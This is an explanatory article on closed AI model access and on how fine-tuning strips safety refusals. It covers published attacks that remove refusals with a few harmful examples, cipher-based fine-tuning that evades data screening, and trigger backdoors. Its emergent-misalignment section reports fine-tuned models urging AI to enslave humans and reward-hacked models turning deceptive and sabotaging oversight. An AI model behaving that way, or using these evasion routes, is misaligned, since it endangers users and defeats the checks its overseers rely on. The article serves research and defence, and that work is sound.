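# Fine-tuning, outside hosting and partner access to closed AI models

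## What a closed model keeps back, and what can be handed over

A closed AI model is one whose developer lets others use it but does not publish its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude models are closed in this sense. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Many commercial arrangements fall between these two cases. Developers license closed models to partners, put them on other companies' machines, install them in government networks and customers' data centres, and let customers retrain them. How closed a model is depends on which of these things its developer has done, and for whom.

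### Weights and safeguards

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights are numbers that start out random. In training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce it, repeating this a very large number of times. The trained weights encode what the model can do. OPT-175B, a model that Meta released in 2022, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The software that runs such a file is fairly generic, so anyone with the weights in readable form and enough hardware can run and alter the model without involving its developer.

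A model's host is the organisation whose machines run it. While the developer is the only host, every prompt passes through its computers, so it can check prompts and answers with a classifier, a separate model trained to recognise harmful content. It can also monitor each account for requests that look harmless individually but worrying together. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) describes another control, the rate limit, which caps how many answers one user can get in a given time. If someone finds a way around the safeguards, the developer can fix it once for every user, because nobody else is running a copy.

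The developer of a closed model can also withdraw it. Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a language model, within three days, after users pointed out risks such as disinformation. Most withdrawals are more routine. OpenAI's *Deprecations* is a running list of dates on which the company shuts off older models, even if customers still like them.

Measures against misuse are usually called "safeguards". They are refusal training, classifiers, account monitoring and the power to cut off access. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Its effects are stored in the weights, so any copy of the weights includes them, and further training can change them. The host runs the other safeguards outside the model, so a person who takes the weights does not get those safeguards.

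### Why one scale is not enough

Solaiman argued for classifying models on a gradient with six levels instead of simply as open or closed. The first level is the fully closed system, which nobody outside the developer can use, such as DeepMind's Gopher when the company announced it. Next comes staged release (OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019), then hosted access through a website or chat window, then access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's. The last two levels are the downloadable model and the fully open one, where the training data and code are also public. By that standard, most of what people call "open" AI is only downloadable. Systems also move along the scale. DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, went from a hosted page to an API in seven months, and GPT-2 ended up as a download.

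The gradient orders systems well by how much outsiders get, but is less good at showing what the developer loses. In Solaiman's levels, the developer can track its users until they can download the model. But a company can now buy the use of Claude inside its own data centre. It gets roughly what an API customer gets, with no file to take away, yet Anthropic cannot see the prompts. That arrangement has no natural place on the gradient. Solaiman does warn that the framework leaves out much of the detail, and her examples stop in 2022.

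A developer can hand over four powers separately: to use the model, to retrain it, to run it without the developer watching, and to copy the weights.

Use is the most limited form of access. The customer sends prompts and receives answers, and the developer keeps everything else, including the choice of customers. OpenAI (2026), for instance, offers GPT-6 Cyber through Amazon's cloud only to eligible customers. Solaiman points out that attackers can still do damage with only the ability to query a model, and cites work that extracted training data from a language model this way.

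In practice, retraining means fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Through a fine-tuning API, the customer uploads the examples, the developer trains the model on its own machines, and the customer then sends prompts to the altered version. Retraining counts as a separate power because the customer changes the weights, possibly including the part that makes the model refuse requests, even though the weights stay with the developer.

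OpenAI is withdrawing self-serve fine-tuning in stages. On May 7, 2026, it closed the service to organisations that had never used it. On July 2, it cut off those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, even active customers cannot start new training jobs. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running only until OpenAI retires the base model.

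Running the model unseen is the newest of the four as a commercial product. Amazon's December 2 announcement, *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), describes the arrangement. The customer provides floor space and power, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, installs and operates racks of AI hardware there, called AI Factories, which run Claude. Prompts and answers stay inside the customer's security perimeter, and the companies that make the models cannot access them. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are offered the same way. Wheatley (2026) writes in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that neither AWS nor Anthropic can access the workloads, but this is the sellers' account of their own product, not an outside auditor's finding.

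According to HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始* (2026), a Japanese news item that reposts a report on Anthropic's system diagram, automated safety checks run inside the customer's data centre, while management and software updates come from an AWS region outside it. If so, screening and patching continue, but nobody at Anthropic can read a suspicious exchange and decide what to make of it.

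Copying differs from the other three powers because it includes them. Anyone with a readable copy can use the model, retrain it and run it unseen, provided they have the hardware, which for large models is substantial. Copying is also the only power a developer cannot take back, and people sometimes gain it without permission. Stability AI began the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with hosted access only, and the weights leaked 12 days later. With encryption, a party may be a custodian of weights, meaning it has them on machines it owns or physically controls, and still be unable to read them. Solaiman listed encryption among the available controls in 2023 but reported that many such protections did not withstand attack. Confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps weights and data encrypted even in memory, is the current attempt to do better.

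### Who holds what

The table lists the usual forms of access. A dagger (†) marks answers that depend on the contract or on a technical design the contract specifies.

| Form of access | Who has the machines | Who can read the weights | Who sees the prompts | Who can retrain | Who can recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Developer | Developer | Developer† | Developer | Developer |
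| Fine-tuning API | Developer | Developer | Developer† | Developer; customer, through the developer's service | Developer |
| Cloud hosting | Cloud company | Developer; cloud company† | Customer; cloud company† | Developer; customer† | Cloud company, at the developer's request† |
| Managed on-premises deployment | Customer houses them, host operates them | Developer; host† | Customer | Developer; customer† | Host, over its network link† |
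| Air-gapped government installation | Government or its contractor† | Developer; government† | Government | Developer; government† | Staff on site† |
| Licence to a partner | Partner† | Developer; partner† | Partner† | Developer; partner† | Developer, by ending the licence† |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Anyone | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone | Nobody |

The developer's view of prompts on its own API carries a dagger because some customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the developer does not store prompts and answers after processing them. In the cloud row, the developer is already less involved. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* names AWS as the data processor, the party that handles the customer's data, for Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers other companies' models. Amazon adds that Bedrock supports "zero operator access" while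 a model is answering, which means the host's own staff cannot read the data being processed. The customer may then be the only one who sees the prompts.

Managed on-premises deployments and air-gapped installations both run on machines in the customer's building, but only the first stays connected to the host. AWS explains that an AI Factory remains connected to an AWS region, so the host can send updates and presumably shut the system down. An air-gapped system has no physical connection to outside networks, so the developer cannot send it anything, and recalling the model requires someone on site to delete the file.

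Nearly every entry in the licence row has a dagger, because "licence" can mean anything from permission to resell access to a full set of weights. The row shows the case where the partner receives the weights. In that case, the developer's power of recall is a legal right to have the partner stop using them, not a technical means of shutting them off.

### Why the number of holders matters

The case for keeping the number of copies small rests on the harm a single bad holder could do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general form of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some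 metal and two sheets of glass. Real nuclear weapons need kilograms of material that is very hard to make, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, at some point it will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups within their borders, no reliable mechanism settles global problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom claims that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

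For the most destructive technologies of this type, one ill-disposed person with access would be enough to cause a catastrophe, so making most holders trustworthy helps surprisingly little. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people with destructive motives might cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent. The reduction is small because nobody knows how many such people a catastrophe would take. Suppose the number could lie anywhere from 1 to 100,000, a range of five factors of ten, each equally likely. Halving the number of bad actors is a shift of 0.3 of a factor of ten, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 6 percentage points.

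Bostrom's argument concerns technologies in general, and applying it to model weights requires the further premise that the model could do great harm in a few wrong hands. If that is true, a restriction protects only as well as the least careful holder does, because a stolen copy works as well as the original. Suppose, for illustration, that five holders each have an independent 1 per cent chance of losing the weights in a year. The chance that at least one does is about 5 per cent, and with fifty such holders it is about 40 per cent. If one of the original five is careless and has a 20 per cent chance, the total rises from 5 to about 23 per cent, so the choice of holders can matter more than their number.

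One of Bostrom's proposals resembles an API. A small number of closely monitored providers could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that customers get the DNA without being able to buy the machine that makes it. He says this sort of restriction fails where the ingredients are already widely available. For AI, that would be the case if an open-weight model could do the same harm as the closed one. Even where restriction works, it may only provide time to prepare other defences before the capability spreads.

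The economist Robin Hanson questioned this premise in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with germs, bombs or computer hacking. He also warned against making policy from extreme and unlikely cases. The first objection is fair, but a record of past harms is poor evidence about a capability that did not exist when those harms occurred. The second is harder to answer, because restrictions have drawbacks even if a catastrophic technology is never invented.

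The main drawback of keeping a model closed is that it concentrates power, which Solaiman treats as one of the most prominent arguments for wider access. The companies able to build these systems already have the data, the computing power and the means to sell the result. If they alone hold the models, they also decide how the models behave and who may study them. They make these decisions mostly in a few Western countries, for users everywhere. In Solaiman's account, gating concentrates power further because somebody has to decide who gets access.

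Bostrom's typology includes a version of the same worry. Besides technology that anyone can misuse, he describes technology that gives a few powerful actors, typically states, both the ability to devastate civilisation and a reason to do it. His example is a nuclear stand-off in which whoever strikes first survives. Limiting the number of holders does not protect against this danger. Bostrom also acknowledges that his paper almost entirely leaves out the drawbacks of the stronger policing and global governance it discusses.

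A developer can answer part of the objection to closed models by selling access widely while keeping few copies, since many people then benefit from a model that few can steal. But the developer can still withdraw access from a ministry or bank that has built its work on the API, and some customers will want their own copy for that reason.

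## What fine-tuning does to a model's safeguards

A fine-tuning API leaves the weights with the provider, but the customer's examples determine how those weights change, and the same weights encode what the model learned from its refusal training.

### A fine-tuning job from upload to use

Each fine-tuning example pairs a prompt with the answer the customer wants. In the format OpenAI used in 2023, an example contained general instructions to the model, a user's message and the desired reply. An insurer might upload a few thousand claims letters, each with a summary by an experienced clerk.

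The provider screens the training file before training. Microsoft checks the data on import, and the job fails if they contain harmful content above a set severity. The customer gets a message naming the categories, such as violence or self-harm. Screening can also block legitimate work. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) wrote that the check had rejected a training file because of violent examples that the organisation's own classifier needed.

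Training then works as it did when the developer first built the model, only on far less data and with the customer's desired answers as the target. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the change in weights, Δθ, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the original weights, and sᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ are the instructions, user's message and desired answer in example i. Each term is zero if the model is certain to give the desired answer, and it grows as that answer becomes less likely. The sum includes no reward for still refusing dangerous requests, so training does nothing to prevent a change that helps with claims letters but also happens to weaken refusals.

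Fine-tuning produces a private variant of the model. Microsoft tests the variant for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. If it passes, the provider runs it on the provider's own machines, with whatever filters the provider applies to that customer's traffic.

### Why refusals are easy to disturb

Developers add refusal training late, after a model has learned from an enormous amount of text, and it seems to change surprisingly little. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares models before and after safety training at each position in their answers. The differences are concentrated in the first few tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces one at a time. The researchers also took a model without safety training and made it more likely to open with the usual words of a refusal, which made it about as safe as a model that had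 gone through the full training. They call this dependence on the first few tokens "shallow safety alignment". If a model declines mainly because its answer starts with an apology, a small change in how it starts can be enough to undo the refusal.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the pattern to how models learn during safety training. The signal that adjusts the weights is strong for the first tokens of an answer and fades over the rest, so the later part stays close to what the model would have written without that training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists two other explanations from earlier research: that safety depends on sparse regions of the weights, and that models revert towards their original training because it involved so much more data. All three explanations could be partly right at once.

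Although a model's safeguards are thin, they have several parts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examines 11 kinds of refusal and finds that each corresponds to a different direction in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Removing refusal directions left other components of refusal in place, so no single component controls refusal. This offers limited protection against fine-tuning, which can disturb many components at once.

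### The early attacks

Qi and colleagues gave the first well-known demonstration on a commercial model. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, on 10 harmful examples, and OpenAI's service charged them less than $0.20. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, summarises the work for policymakers.

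The researchers wrote 330 test requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies forbid. None of the requests appeared in the training data. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After fine-tuning, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, fine-tuning on 10 examples raised the share from 0.3 to 50 per cent, and 100 examples raised it to 80 per cent.

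Ten examples are too few to teach a model much about malware or bombs. Henderson and colleagues therefore conclude that fine-tuning removed the guardrails and exposed abilities the model already had. The grades measure how willing the model had become to help, but not whether help from GPT-3.5 would have made a criminal more dangerous.

Stronger models can also lose their safeguards through fine-tuning. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes a red-teaming exercise, a deliberate search for weaknesses, that the researchers ran with OpenAI. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of refusal training.) After fine-tuning on 340 examples, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 94.9 per cent of 59 test prompts, up from 6.8 per cent. The researchers estimated that repeating the work would cost under $245.

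The 6.8 per cent amounts to four prompts, one of which only asked for tax advice. The 94.9 per cent is also a little high, because it counts answers that helped while advising against the act, and because the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. The altered model answered 10 of 16 more difficult requests straight away. Removing the refusals left the model about as capable as before. It scored 81.3 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 82.0 for the original.

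*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, February 2025), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that the strongest models OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then offered for fine-tuning refused almost all harmful test requests before fine-tuning and complied with most of them afterwards.

All of these models are now old, and customers cannot simply repeat the experiments on today's best ones. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) identifies the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 as the largest frontier model that customers can fine-tune through OpenAI's public service, which OpenAI is closing in stages. The results still matter for any provider that offers fine-tuning of a stronger model to the public or to selected partners.

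### Damage nobody intended

Most customers who fine-tune a model want better summaries or a particular tone of voice. To test the effect of this kind of fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues also trained the same two models on popular public datasets with no harmful purpose. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions and answers about images. The table gives the share of the 330 harmful requests whose answers received the worst grade.

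| Training data | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Alpaca | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | 18.8% |

This is much less than the deliberate attacks achieved, but most companies would not knowingly release a model that assists with a quarter or a third of forbidden requests. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others, so a quick test on a few violent prompts could easily miss the damage. On Llama-2, larger adjustments per training step and smaller batches of examples generally weakened the safeguards further, so customers who choose those settings carelessly can add to the harm.

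Qi and colleagues suggest two causes. One is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old behaviour as they learn new behaviour. The other is a possible tension between being helpful and being harmless. Alpaca and Dolly consist of instructions that the model should follow, so training on them may teach it to follow instructions in general. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral, two small open-weight models, also became easier to misuse after training on narrower data (school mathematics problems, film-review sentiment or code). This looks more like forgetting, and it suggests that companies with narrower data face the risk too.

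The size of the effect varies a good deal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Rim and colleagues that reported a rise of only 6.51 per cent in harmful answers after benign fine-tuning for models of the standard design.

Screening the training file does not help here, since it contains nothing harmful to find. Testing the finished variant can help, but such tests also go wrong. One customer complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, that a variant of GPT-4.1 mini had failed the company's safety tests. The training data were ordinary questions about data analysis, with the steps of the analysis as answers. The customer then reran an older job that had passed, with the same data and settings, and it failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this, which suggests that the tests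 were at fault rather than the model, though the customer had no way to tell from the outside.

Qi and colleagues imagine a school chatbot whose developers trust the original model's safety and never check the fine-tuned version. Henderson and colleagues therefore recommend that providers warn customers that fine-tuning may remove the model's safeguards.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, which makes it too ready to do as users ask. It can also lead a model to offer harmful ideas that users did not ask for, as Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the press release for the published paper, the model then gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original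 model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

The 20 per cent figure overstates how often this happens. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues chose those eight questions after seeing the answers, because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

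Still, the effect is real, and training data other than insecure code can cause it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers in the same fields did not. After training on bad car advice, the model responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and human reviewers are also more likely to miss them.

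Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct features, to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they labelled a "toxic persona", had become more active in the misaligned models. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed them. The likely explanation is that the model had already learned from its training text to imitate such characters, who give wrong answers on purpose. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) strengthens this explanation by extracting the persona before training any misaligned model, so the persona cannot just be a by-product of the misalignment.

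Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both of their training runs. Each of those two has over 200 billion weights. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that all four of its models became misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, including one whose original training was designed to make it better behaved.

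The choice of training data probably explains much of the gap. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which fine-tuning on insecure code had no effect on one mid-sized model, Qwen3-32B, while bad medical advice misaligned it in about 42 per cent of cases. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that even within one model, the effect differs a lot from question to question.

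The misalignment may also be avoidable. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models at intervals during training and found that misalignment mostly appeared after the model had learned the task. In five of the seven training runs that went wrong, stopping earlier would have prevented the misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the new skill. With GPT-4o, where outsiders cannot stop the training partway, making much smaller adjustments at each step removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

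Repairing a model after harmful fine-tuning is less certain to work. Wang and colleagues reversed the effect of training on insecure code by retraining on 200 harmless examples. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), which studied models that also process images, similar retraining lowered the misalignment score in one test case only from 95 to 55.

An ordinary customer should probably worry less than the bank-robbing example suggests. When Wang and colleagues used data that people had written naturally, they saw broad misalignment only if the variant had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A firm whose records are mostly correct is more likely to end up with weaker refusals than with a malicious model. A firm that trains on years of bad advice, or rewards a model for passing tests by cheating, faces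 more risk. In OpenAI's experiments, rewarding a model for cheating at real coding tasks did not make it broadly malicious, but did make it more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

### Is a fine-tunable closed model as risky as an open one?

Henderson and colleagues argued from the 2023 results that a closed model with a fine-tuning API is much closer in risk to an open-weight model than people assume, and at one point they wrote of "the same risks". They thought policymakers should focus less on the distinction between open and closed models and more on how people use the models.

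They have a good case on refusals. Fine-tuning on the same small set of examples broke the refusals of both GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. GPT-3.5, the closed model, was if anything the easier target, because the attacker needed no hardware and no skill in running a training job.

But the provider of a closed model still runs the variant, so its classifiers can block harmful answers even when the model produces them. Murphy and colleagues say that a simple filter on answers would have stopped their attacks on the closed models, and they fault developers for not having one. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can leave the filter out.

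The provider can also delete the variant. Normally only one customer has access to it, and that customer doesn't have a copy. But anyone who strips the refusals from an open-weight model can post the result for everyone to use.

This reply holds as long as the provider screens the variant's answers, the customer cannot switch the screening off, and the harm is visible in the text. Step-by-step instructions for a weapon would meet the last condition, but many other harmful outputs would not. Microsoft's *default safety policies* cover hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material and attempts to hijack the model through its prompts. Code with a hidden security hole and subtly wrong pension advice fit none of these categories. A classifier trained to catch obvious misuse may therefore let through much of what an emergently misaligned model produces.

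The customer may also have permission to loosen the filters. Microsoft describes all of its safety policies as configurable, and Ayala's organisation already had approval to change them. Some customers have good reasons to do this, such as companies that moderate violent content. But if a customer has loosened the filters and its fine-tuning has also weakened the model's refusals, the provider depends on account monitoring to notice misuse.

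Deletion only prevents future harm, so it works well against a fraud operation that needs a model every day but badly against someone who already has the one dangerous answer they needed. Murphy and colleagues warn that no known method guarantees safety against attackers more sophisticated than themselves. Henderson and colleagues concede that closed models may be easier to defend in the long run, but customers would lose some privacy because the provider has to inspect what they send.

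The model behind an API may be more capable than an open one, although people comparing open and closed models usually assume they are equally capable. A well-guarded variant of a very capable model could still be more dangerous than an unguarded copy of a weak one. Murphy and colleagues therefore propose that developers assess every fine-tunable model, open or closed, as if it never refused a request.

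The provider's response is weakest where it cannot see the model's outputs. If a customer is allowed to retrain a model and run it in its own data centre, with filters it controls and no outsider reading the traffic, it has most of what someone who downloads open weights has, except that it cannot pass the model on.

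## How providers screen and restrict fine-tuning

A provider that keeps the weights can choose its fine-tuning customers and the models it offers them, screen their data, alter the training, test the resulting variant and monitor its output. The first few of these controls take little effort to apply and are fairly easy to get around. The more promising ones have mostly appeared in research papers.

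### Who may fine-tune

Fine-tuning away a model's refusals can cost less than a dollar, so a provider that wants to keep out anonymous attackers has to verify its customers' identities or serve only organisations it already knows, which also excludes honest newcomers. Neither measure prevents a known customer from accidentally weakening the refusals with harmless data, or stops an attacker who has taken over that customer's account.

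OpenAI is going further by closing self-serve fine-tuning altogether. New and inactive customers have already lost access. In mid-November, OpenAI was still giving the remaining customers until January 6, 2027. It has since moved the deadline up to December 15, 2026, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), which quotes the new notice.

Existing fine-tuned variants will not last much longer. Variants of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano stopped working on October 23, as OpenAI had announced in April. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini leave the API on January 14, 2027, along with every variant built on them. A customer who trains a variant in mid-December can use it for about a month. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave three months' notice for these models, although its policy promises six,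 and that customers cannot redo their fine-tuning on another OpenAI model. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, one customer asked whether the money spent on a variant of GPT-4.1 mini was wasted.

OpenAI says it is ending self-serve fine-tuning because fewer customers need it. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". The explanation is plausible, although Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for prompt-based approaches. A forum poster suspected a shortage of computing power instead.

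Safety may have played a part in OpenAI's decision to retire the models, but there is little evidence that it did. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice when safety or compliance requires it, and the notice for the GPT-4 models was short, but the company gave no reason. Under the same policy, OpenAI may offer dedicated capacity to developers who want to keep using a model after its shutdown date. That offer would be odd if OpenAI were retiring models because it feared their fine-tuned versions, although the policy is general and may not cover those versions.

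The closure also applies only to the self-serve platform. OpenAI has trained models for individual customers through a custom models programme, and it announced the programme's expansion in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024).

### Which models they may fine-tune

Removing refusals mostly exposes what a model could already do, so a provider can limit the damage by offering only its weaker models for fine-tuning. This also makes it harder for attackers to hide what they are doing. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), co-written by researchers at Anthropic, reports that larger models are better at learning secret codes through fine-tuning. The model in the study could not produce harmful answers in the two most secure codes the researchers tried, but they expect future models to manage harder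 ones.

These restrictions leave customers training old models. OpenAI did not open the GPT-5 family to ordinary fine-tuning customers. In April 2026, a reply in the forum thread *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026) confirmed that the public documentation did not list those models as tunable. According to a customer in the thread, when the closure began, customers could use the GPT-4.1 family for training on examples and o4-mini for reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. With o4-mini gone, only GPT-4.1 remains, in a version from April 2025. By December 2026, OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.2 Sol to customers leaving GPT-5, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). GPT-4.1 is more than a year and a half older than that model and probably much less capable. As a replacement for GPT-4.1, OpenAI suggests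 GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the three newer models whose prices TecAdmin compares.

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models separately, so OpenAI's closure of its own service does not by itself end Microsoft's. In February 2026, Microsoft extended training on the summer 2024 versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers of Foundry, its AI platform (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila, 2026).

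Sawers reported in May 2026 that business customers could still fine-tune Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and Claude through Amazon Bedrock. In 2025, Google let customers tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best general model. Amazon, by contrast, opened fine-tuning in 2024 for Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude model of its generation. If that is still the only Claude model available for fine-tuning, customers are limited to one more than two years older than Claude Opus 5.5. Amazon also lets customers fine-tune its own Nova models.

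### Screening the training data

A classifier that screens the training file should catch attacks that rely on openly harmful examples. It also blocks some honest customers, such as the organisation whose violent examples Microsoft rejected.

Screening misses ordinary data that weaken refusals by accident, as well as data whose harm is not visible in any single example. An attacker can teach the model a code so that the training file and later requests look innocent or meaningless to anyone who does not know it. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* reports that OpenAI's moderation classifier caught 0.2 per cent of harmful requests in one such code and none in six others. Subtler attacks may not need a code. Davies and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can convey information through its choice between harmless phrases, which leaves very little for a text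 classifier to detect.

### Changing the training itself

The provider can also make safety part of the training objective. The simplest way is to mix examples of proper refusals into the customer's file. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, found that this works when the file contains few harmful examples but fails when it contains many, because the refusals and the harmful examples push the weights in opposite directions.

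Their method removes the part of the customer's push that works against safety. At each step, a training program computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight showing how a small change in that weight would affect the error. SafeGrad computes two: g_user from the customer's examples, and g_align from a small set of harmful prompts that the provider keeps for the purpose. It then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A negative total means that a step towards the customer's goal would make the model less safe. In that case, SafeGrad replaces g_user with

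g′_user = g_user − (g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) g_align

Suppose a model had only two weights, with g_align = (1, 0) and g_user = (−1, 2). The dot product is −1, so the gradients conflict, and the formula gives g′_user = (0, 2). The customer's data still influence the second weight but no longer push the first one against the safety gradient. SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient and updates the weights.

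The safety gradient penalises the new model for departing from the original on the provider's harmful prompts, based on the probabilities each gives to every possible next token. The model learns more from each example this way than from the text of a refusal. With 10 safety examples, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 4.6 per cent of test prompts, compared with 31.5 per cent when the researchers used the text of refusals as the target.

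In the main experiment, the customer's file held 1,000 examples, most of them film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. The researchers replaced between 5 and 25 per cent of the examples with harmful ones, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, on the file. They gave the fine-tuned model 1,000 harmful prompts and used another model to judge its answers.

| Defence | Harmful answers, 5% of file harmful | Harmful answers, 25% of file harmful | Accuracy on reviews, 25% of file harmful |
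|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.0% |
| Refusals mixed in | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.3% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.9% |

Honest customers would lose almost no accuracy, but the training took about 3.8 times as much GPU memory and time as ordinary fine-tuning. A version without the comparison with the original model took about twice as much, but it left 11.7 per cent of answers harmful in one test, compared with 4.4 per cent for the full method.

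These results are good, but they come from an easy version of the problem. Yi and colleagues tested only models with 4 to 8 billion weights, and they took their safety examples and test prompts from related collections. They also did not measure the accidental damage that clean data can do. They found almost no conflict between the two gradients on clean data, so the surgery would have little to remove, and any protection would have to come mainly from the added safety gradient. A coded attack would probably get through, because a model can learn to answer coded prompts while behaving exactly like the original on the provider's plain-language prompts.

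### Testing the finished variant

Testing a fine-tuned variant before release can show whether it has stopped refusing harmful requests, whatever the cause, including accidental changes that data screening cannot detect. However, the tests are unreliable, so some customers' harmless variants fail.

The tests cannot catch behaviour that appears only under conditions the testers have not thought of. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors that leave a model behaving normally until its input contains a certain pattern, such as a word, a topic or a switch of language. Similarly, a variant that has learned a secret code can refuse a question in plain English but answer the same question in code. Adding more test prompts helps only if one of them happens to fit the pattern.

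Li and colleagues also paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning. A defence designed for one stage rarely stopped an attack from another. Results varied by model, so a provider would need to repeat the tests for each new model it offers.

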